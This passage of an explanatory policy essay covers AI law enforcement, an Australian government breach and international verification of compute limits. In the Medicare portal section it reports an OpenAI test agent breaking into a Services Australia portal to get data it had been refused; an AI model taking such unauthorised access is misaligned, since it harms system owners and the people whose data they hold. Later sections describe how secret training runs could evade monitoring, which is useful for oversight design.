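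The directive may have been justified, since officials sometimes know of a threat they cannot describe in public. But the public has no reliable way to tell a justified order from one that punishes a company for its politics, and the administration had blacklisted this company four months earlier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that any attempt to restrict a model should involve mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override the decision. Full disclosure could be dangerous before a flaw is fixed, but a judge with a security clearance could examine the evidence within days, and the government could publish it once the danger had passed.

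The episode should trouble supporters of strong oversight, because one of the few times an American authority took a frontier model out of use, it used a procedure with hardly any public accountability. Officials already have part of the power to halt a model. A statute that let them do so on stated grounds, with quick court review, would give them the full power and make it harder to abuse.

### What a violation costs

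For general-purpose models, the EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets a ministry investigate companies and order them to stop a violation. But its fines are capped at 30 million won, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year.

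The next table applies these maximums to a company with a yearly turnover of 20 billion, treating a dollar and a euro as equal.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Share of yearly turnover | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California, New York, Illinois | 1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| South Korea | About 20,000 | 0.0001% | About half a minute |

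A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if its gain, G, is larger than the fine, F, multiplied by the chance of being caught and fined, p. The fine therefore deters only if

p × F > G

Suppose a tenth of the company's revenue depends on a new model, and a proper safety assessment would delay the release by two weeks. Skipping the assessment would gain the company about 77 million (2 billion × 14/365). In Illinois, a fine for a single violation would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, and the maximum fines would exceed the gain only after 27 violations. Under the EU's maximum fine, a chance of about 13% of being caught would be enough to deter it. This example slightly overstates the gain, because some customers would still buy after the delay.

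California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million before passing the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. On the figures above, even the original amounts would have been too small to matter to the largest developers.

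Money is only part of the deterrent. A lawsuit by a state's attorney general would embarrass a company that sells itself as careful, and the company's internal messages could become evidence. Someone injured by a model could cite the violation in an ordinary claim for damages, although neither New York nor Illinois lets private parties sue under its act. These pressures work better on a company with a reputation to protect than on one that doesn't care what regulators think.

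The three acts also impose their main penalties only on *large* frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with no sales must report a critical safety incident to California, but SB 53 provides no fine if it fails to do so. The state might be able to use its general law on unfair business practices instead.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has begun with requests for information, the mildest of its new powers. This is a sensible start, because before the Commission can fine a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and let the provider reply, so it needs to build a case first. It is too early to draw conclusions from the lack of dramatic action. A better test will be whether the AI Office runs its own evaluation when a provider's answers are unconvincing.

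New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until 2027. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and an early dispute shows how hard it is to hold a company to a framework it wrote itself. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. To rule on the allegation, a court would have to decide what OpenAI had meant by that wording.

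Developers can also rewrite a commitment in their framework that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework significantly to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this lets a developer relax a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change afterwards. The public would at least learn of the change, which was not guaranteed when frameworks were voluntary.

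The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of incidents, without company names, by January 2027. If the office has received very few reports in a year like 2026, legislators will have good evidence that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

### The accord and the attempts to override the states

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 commits its signatories, who include the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. Tam lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. No agency can fine a company for breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that plainly broke a public promise might face legal consequences, but only if the agency chose to sue over an agreement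 with the president.

Meanwhile the federal government has tried several times to clear away the state laws:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California's law followed this failure.
- In December 2025 Trump signed his order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funds.
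- In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that asks Congress for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that displaces state laws on the same subject. Longe (2026), of the free-market James Madison Institute, praised it as Washington's first serious attempt to govern AI, but warned that Congress could still get it wrong.

These efforts have not stopped states from passing AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the RAISE Act as the first major state AI law to pass despite Trump's order, and Illinois followed seven months later. Both states copied most of the text of California's SB 53, which weakens the argument that developers face fifty different sets of rules. A company that already complies with SB 53 has to add an audit, two registrations and a faster incident report.

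The states sometimes accept the case for uniform rules. California and Illinois both forbid their own cities to regulate frontier developers in this area, and both allow for a federal standard. California may let a company satisfy its incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, even if the company then reports only to the federal government. Illinois would also accept a federal substitute, but only if it required independent audits at least as strict as its own. Whether the substitute is at least as strict is a good test for pre-emption in general. A national law that gave some authority at least the powers it took from the states would keep every system under at least as much oversight as before. If the law instead cancelled the state duties and relied on voluntary tests, it would create the largest legal exemption in the country.

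### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a structure much like that of the state laws, with the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could change by rule. Large frontier developers would have to publish frameworks and report incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organisations to continuously examine their governance and safeguards.

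Unlike the state laws, the bill would have an under secretary at the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The under secretary would also license the verifiers. A developer could no longer satisfy the law with a vague framework, and a verifier that was too lenient with its clients could lose its licence. This would fix the most serious weakness of SB 53, but how well it worked would depend on the under secretary, who could set the minimum very low.

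Other proposals go further. Tam's survey of the bipartisan bills mentions evaluations before release and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, and one reported draft would let the Commerce Department halt models. Such a power would need clear grounds and quick access to a court, as the Anthropic directive showed.

No federal bill is likely to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when H.R. 9925 will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, supporters would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate, which looks achievable for a bill with Republican sponsors. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators, who would have to break with Trump.

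Supporters of oversight may find it easier to bargain with Trump than to fight his veto. He needs Congress to get the pre-emption he wants, and most supporters want binding federal duties, which would be hard to enact without his signature. Restrepo says the question of pre-emption has held up federal AI policy for years, and it is also the most valuable thing either side has to trade. Supporters have some reason to wait, because the state laws grow stronger in 2027 and 2028 if Congress does nothing, but the companies have a reason to settle before Illinois's first audits begin.

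## How far can one country's rules reach beyond its borders?

The US government's choices also affect people who can't vote in the United States, because most of the leading AI developers outside China are American. In 2026, an American company's experiment went wrong on an Australian government server, and Australia found it could do little in response.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a question about medical spending in an internal test. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the public versions' usual safeguards. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled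 in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
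| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The damage was small. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

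OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It attributed the four weeks between discovering the intrusion and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). But Australia's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, as Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government might still not know about it if OpenAI had not reviewed its old runs.

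### What Australia could compel

Australia could examine its own servers and ask OpenAI for help, but it could not make the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, come to Sydney, because an Australian committee has no practical way to enforce a summons abroad. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both stayed away from a parliamentary inquiry into AI, as *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) had reported they would. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). OpenAI made these useful concessions voluntarily.

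Australia's computer-crime law can apply to someone abroad if the effects occur in Australia. The main obstacle to a prosecution was proving intent, as it is under American law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend anything. A prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge on the part of the company or a person in it. The federal police never opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

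On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and published them, but not the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. It also suggests legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, and an offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their own models. A prosecutor would have to show only that the company had not taken reasonable steps. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

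None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Albanese also promised a regulator that can impose large fines, under a bill planned for 2027. Even under that law, Australia would have trouble punishing an executive in San Francisco. Its extradition treaty with the United States covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries, and the United States has no general crime of failing to prevent an AI model's misbehaviour.

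Faster reporting in America would not necessarily have helped either. Even if New York's 72-hour deadline had been in force and the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to tell officials in New York, who have no duty to inform the Australian government.

### Rules for whoever sells here

A country's most obvious leverage over foreign developers is access to its own customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact. The registration rules in New York and Illinois work similarly. In 2023 the US Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly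 all of the pigs. That precedent helps the state AI laws but does not settle every challenge to them.

A company can refuse a country's terms and withdraw the service they cover. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a bill that would have made it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amend the bill. After Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, removed news there too and did not quickly restore it.

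A company with no assets in a country can also ignore that country's fines. Dutch regulators fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition firm, €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable. A large developer with European offices and customers could not ignore a fine so easily, so fines work best on companies that already have substantial business in the place that imposes them.

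Rules tied to market access also work poorly for systems that nobody sells. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not on offer in Australia or anywhere else, so a law about products would not have covered it. Australia could instead require any company that sells an AI service to Australians to report harm that any of its models causes in Australia, released or not. Because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Australians, this duty would cover harm from its internal tests, but it would not apply to a laboratory that sells nothing in the country.

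### One strict version or several

A country with strict rules can also protect people elsewhere if companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. In her account, it depends partly on how much business a company would lose by leaving the strict market and how much it would cost to make a separate version of its product for that market.

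Some companies apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide, while others limit them to where they are required, sometimes under the same law. When the EU's data-protection rules took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in them to customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms to its American ones. Apple gave the iPhone a standard charging socket everywhere after the EU required one, but it allowed rival app stores only in the EU when the EU required that. Making iPhones with a different socket for other markets would require a second production line, whereas Apple can restrict app stores by checking which country the customer is in.

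AI developers have also withheld or delayed products in the EU. In 2024, Meta kept some open-weight models that handle images from being released there, blaming unpredictable regulation. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about four months after its American release, following questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. OpenAI, by contrast, published a single governance framework to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice.

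The cost of making separate versions explains most of these cases, and it suggests which AI rules will have effects abroad. A developer can hardly secure a model's weights against theft for Europeans alone, and the safeguards it adds after testing a model for dangerous abilities will often be useful everywhere. But notices, filters, age checks and reports are easy to vary by country. A developer can give European regulators a full account of an incident without telling Australian regulators about it, so Australians may benefit from European testing rules but still need their own reporting law.

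### Middle powers acting together

Countries too small to set terms alone might set them together. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the plan, which also includes shared testing facilities and a common system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr want an agreed agenda in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

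The economics are simple. A developer will accept the terms if the profit it would lose by leaving, R, is larger than the cost of complying, C. Testing a model costs about the same however many countries require it. Suppose that C is 600 million a year and that each of six countries brings in a profit of 200 million:

one country: 200 million < 600 million, so the developer leaves

six countries: 6 × 200 million = 1,200 million > 600 million, so the developer complies

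With these invented numbers, the club would still work if two members left. If a third left, the developer would be indifferent, and if a fourth left, the club would fail. Each government therefore has a reason to let the others bear the burden while it keeps unrestricted access to the best models.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, solved a similar problem. Its members agreed to stop buying those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so staying out became expensive. But the largest producers, including the United States, were founding members, whereas LaForge and Orr's plan would target the largest producers.

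That makes retaliation the main danger. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that Washington has already used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. It could go further and cut off access to AI models. A foreign hospital that relies on one to find flaws in its software might not want its government to risk a repeat of June's 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models. An adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development.

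A coalition is beginning to form. Norway and Finland led a statement by 20 countries and the EU calling for measures to control frontier models. Signatories include Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls it "just a call to action" and notes that Britain did not sign. A shared duty to report incidents would be a sensible first test of the group, since it would place little burden on developers, OpenAI says it supports the idea, and Australia and Britain are considering one. Conditions on release would be much harder to agree on.

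### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a more formal arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify the countries that meet them. It would assess national regulators and leave them to supervise companies. Certified countries would bar imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI needs.

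In an invented example, the country of Norvia has a regulator that employs engineers and has the power to enter laboratories. A second country, Sedonia, has copied Norvia's statute but employs no inspectors.

| | Norvia (certified) | Sedonia (uncertified) |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI services to members | Allowed | Barred |
| Selling goods made with domestic AI | Allowed | Barred |
| Buying advanced chips from members | Allowed | Refused |
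| Treatment of uncertified countries | Must apply the same bans | Free to choose |

A Sedonian firm that makes medical scanners with a locally trained model loses its customers in Norvia. It can move, switch to a model from a certified country, or press its government to hire inspectors. If Sedonia hires them, the body reviews the regulator again and the bans end. Under the strict version of the plan, Norvia would lose its own certificate if it kept buying the cheap scanners, which is how the system would spread without a world government to enforce it.

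The proposal borrows from international bodies that already assess states. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, and the United States uses the organisation's standards to decide which countries' airlines may expand there. The United States downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until September 2023. The International Maritime Organization audits how states supervise the ships that fly their flags, and ports can detain dangerous ships. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks then treat business with them as riskier.

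These bodies are much tougher on weak states than on strong ones. In 2016 the Task Force gave the United States its lowest mark for letting people hide who owns a company, yet it never put the country on its list of problem jurisdictions. An AI body would face an even harder case. American federal testing is voluntary, so a strict reading might leave the United States uncertified, and few governments would then ban nearly every leading model. Lowering the standard until the United States passed would keep the system running, but the certificate would mean little.

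Customs officers would also struggle to apply the bans. They can look up where an aircraft is registered, but not whether an engineer in Sedonia used a banned model to design a valve. Files of model weights cross borders without passing through customs. The bans would work better for hosted services and large suppliers with records to check than for ordinary goods. The proposal does not cover military AI.

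### Chips as leverage

Advanced chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including chips made in Taiwan.

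In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that made this control something like certification by one country. It gave 18 close allies almost free access to chips, set limits for most other countries and barred adversaries such as China. Buyers could get more chips if their data centres met security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

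A government can also use the same power to raise money. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The arrangement did not require anyone to accept inspectors or tests.

Smugglers weaken the controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The wide range shows how little officials know about where the chips go. Controls also don't affect chips a developer already owns, and they give China a strong reason to make its own.

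Chip controls give Australia almost no leverage over OpenAI, because they restrict foreign buyers and OpenAI is based in the United States, which issues the licences. Some middle powers have more to bargain with. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory in AI chips, Japanese firms supply essential materials, and the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. If those governments restricted supplies together, they could slow American developers as well as Chinese ones. They would also hurt their own best companies and invite a quick response from the US government, so threatening such restrictions is more credible as a defence against being cut off than as a way to demand audits.

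### Accepting one another's tests

Governments can extend their reach more modestly by trusting each other's regulators. If Canada accepted a British test of a model, the developer would face one examination instead of two, and Canada would need fewer experts. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but they first spent years assessing each other's inspectors.

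Governments have a forum for testing AI models together, but no agreement that requires them to accept each other's results. Ten members, including Australia, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, starting with Llama 3.1 405B and later moving on to agents, and have found that details such as translation and model settings can affect the results. This work has to come before any agreement to accept foreign results, because a regulator can't rely on a foreign score it couldn't reproduce.

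Australia could gain much from such an agreement. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Marles wants independent tests of new models, which the country's young AI Safety Institute would carry out. The institute cannot examine every frontier model alone. Sharing results would let it concentrate on Australian concerns, such as how agents behave on government websites.

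Countries that rely on another country's regulator risk adopting its mistakes. Aviation authorities around the world had largely relied on the American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the EU's regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. It could do so because it had kept its own engineers and the legal power to refuse approval.

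## Could an international body oversee AI?

Friendly governments can trust one another's tests, but that does not let them check what a laboratory in another country is training. They would need an international body with its own inspectors, or an agreement under which rivals inspect each other, and neither exists yet for AI.

### What the existing bodies can do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel has 40 members, all experts, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. It reviews existing research and summarises it in one report a year, meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The first report was due in July 2026 at a Geneva meeting of the Global Dialogue, where all UN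 members can discuss AI governance. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can demand documents from a company or enter a data centre.

A panel without inspectors can still be useful. The UN's climate panel has none either, but it gave negotiators a shared account of the facts. The AI panel has a harder job because some of the most important facts concern unreleased models, and little published research covers them.

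The United States and China have a separate channel. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a line of communication for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Another exchange is due by November. The incident line would help if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese server, because the US government could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But neither government has announced that it will let the other check anything.

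The UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, also met in September to discuss AI. IPS Journal complains that, apart from the member states, Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry, and that the Council's focus on peace and security left out jobs and discrimination.

### Who wants a stronger body

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly in September raised AI, according to an internal UN report cited in Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Britain proposed global principles, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. IPS Journal says a joint statement led by Finland and Norway proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, while Regroup Playbook reports only that the statement urged countries to explore whether they need a new institution. Regroup Playbook's account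 seems more likely, since governments seldom agree on a new agency in a first joint statement.

Several prominent figures want binding rules. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter quoted in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, asked for binding, globally agreed rules after the Seoul AI summit in 2024, according to The Elders. In September 2026, she and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Pope Leo XIV said in October that the missing piece was institutions.

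In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *Time* reported that OpenAI lobbied the same year for lighter requirements in the EU's AI Act. A company may find it easier to support a world agency that is decades away than a regulator that is about to open. This is a reason to give their endorsement little weight, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

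### Four designs

Most of the proposals borrow from nuclear diplomacy. The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Most of these inspections stem from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspectors in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that governments negotiated the agency, the treaty and the later cuts in American and Soviet arsenals separately. AI institutions could therefore also come in stages.

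Belfield (2024) develops three of the designs in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would begin by testing frontier models, building on the network of national AI institutes. Later it would monitor whether countries followed agreed safeguards, and eventually it would try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would have to spread the technology's benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

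His Secure Chips Agreement resembles the NPT. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would do random checks to confirm that it was still where its owner said it was.

The third design is a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. In Belfield's version, the United States, its allies and AI companies would form a partnership to take over the largest training runs. It could guard one set of facilities better than several competing companies guard theirs. But CERN has no power to stop other physicists from doing experiments, and a joint AI laboratory would reduce racing only if other developers stopped their own large training runs. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy, in which an international authority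 would own the dangerous facilities, but the Soviet Union refused. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan.

The fourth design is a ban on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) for a ban now rather than after another warning. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* gives the main reason, which is that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and nobody has a technical method for keeping people in control of it. A 2025 public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for keeping a ban in place until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support.

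The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and dangerous research. People could keep using the AI applications they already have. The agreement would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, so it would forbid new models on the scale of those companies already sell. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need monitoring.

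| Design | Who joins | What inspectors check | Who decides | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Countries with frontier developers first, then others | National regulation, later data centres | In the IAEA, a board of 35 governments | In the IAEA, a report to the UN Security Council |
| Treaty like the NPT | Countries that want advanced chips | Chip registry and ownership | Member governments, on the agency's findings | Loss of chip imports |
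| Joint laboratory | Founding governments and companies | Its own facilities | Whoever funds it | Nothing for outsiders, unless a ban accompanies it |
| Ban on superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Chip clusters, training runs and some research | An elected council and a conference of all members | Escalating measures, with force as a last resort |

The last row combines MIRI's agreement with a similar draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders. Under Article III of the draft treaty, a conference of all members sets policy, adopts the budget and elects an executive council, which reports to it on compliance. The chemical weapons organisation has almost the same structure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have governments destroy an illegal data centre if nothing else worked.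 That is the riskiest part of any of the designs, because a mistaken report about a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train above a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of public institutes could pause development when the risk was unacceptable. Unlike a ban, which would stop development until scientists agreed that it was safe, this treaty would let developers continue until an auditor found a reason to stop them. It therefore depends much more on tests, and current tests are weakest for the most capable models.

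### How inspectors would check a limit on training

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is most plausible for limits on large training runs, because these need so much equipment. An advanced chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) needs

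10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips

With their servers and cooling, chips like these draw very roughly 1.4 kilowatts each. The next table also shows smaller runs.

| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Electricity demand | American homes with the same average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | About 37,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | About 3,700 |
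| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | About 370 |

A government would struggle to hide the first of these from another country's satellites, but the third could fit in the basement of an office building. A cheat could also use fewer chips by taking longer. The largest run would need only about 7,900 chips if it took a year instead of 90 days.

Verification would then have four steps.

1. **Find the chips.** Inspectors start from manufacturers' sales records and look for large buyers. They compare these with electricity use and with infrared images, which show the heat from a data centre that nobody has declared.
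2. **Declare the runs.** Each developer reports where it will train a model, on how many chips, for how long and with how many operations in total.
3. **Check the declarations.** Inspectors compare them with usage logs and power records. They can also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield describes. If a supposedly idle chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared run.
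4. **Visit.** Inspectors count chips, examine seals and look for equipment that is missing from the register.

Random checks are very effective for chips in the register. If a company secretly uses 2% of the chips at a site, the chance that 200 random puzzles all miss them is 0.98^200, or about 2%. The first step matters most because the puzzles can't detect unregistered chips.

Splitting a secret training run between sites makes each site harder to spot from above but gives visiting inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose a country has 200 declared sites and inspectors visit 20 at random each year. If the run is at one site, they have a 10% chance of visiting it. If the run is spread over ten sites, they have about a 66% chance of visiting at least one, although they still have to recognise the violation.

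MIRI's agreement deals with small sites by requiring every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to move to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The rule closes most of the gap, but it would also apply to many university laboratories and ordinary businesses, so enforcing it would require far more inspectors than enforcing a limit that affected only a few large companies.

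Checking what a declared cluster is doing is harder than checking that it exists. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI progress by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company would log every job, with the chips, hours and purpose, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that this method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. But 6% of a million chips of the kind above could do nearly 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for a frontier training run.

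### What works now and what does not exist yet

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 methods of this kind by how ready they are. Five of them show the pattern.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | They leave out developers' own data centres |
| Measuring electricity use | Usable now to find large sites | It cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
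| Software that recognises training jobs | Usable now if the data centre cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can split a job between providers |
| Meters on the chip that count operations | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

The software in the third row has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but it would still raise many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 legitimate jobs and 20 secret training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each. It would flag 19 of the secret runs and 500 of the legitimate jobs, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. Inspectors could use it to choose what to investigate, but not to accuse anyone.

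An on-chip meter would be far better evidence. Engineers have proposed three ways to build one:

- Thousands of tiny locks spread across the chip could each shut down part of it when an authorised allowance of operations ran out. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of those on an H100. Their weakness is that they lie exposed across the surface of the chip.
- One guard processor in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. It is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
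- Software could read the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because engineers designed those counters for finding bugs.

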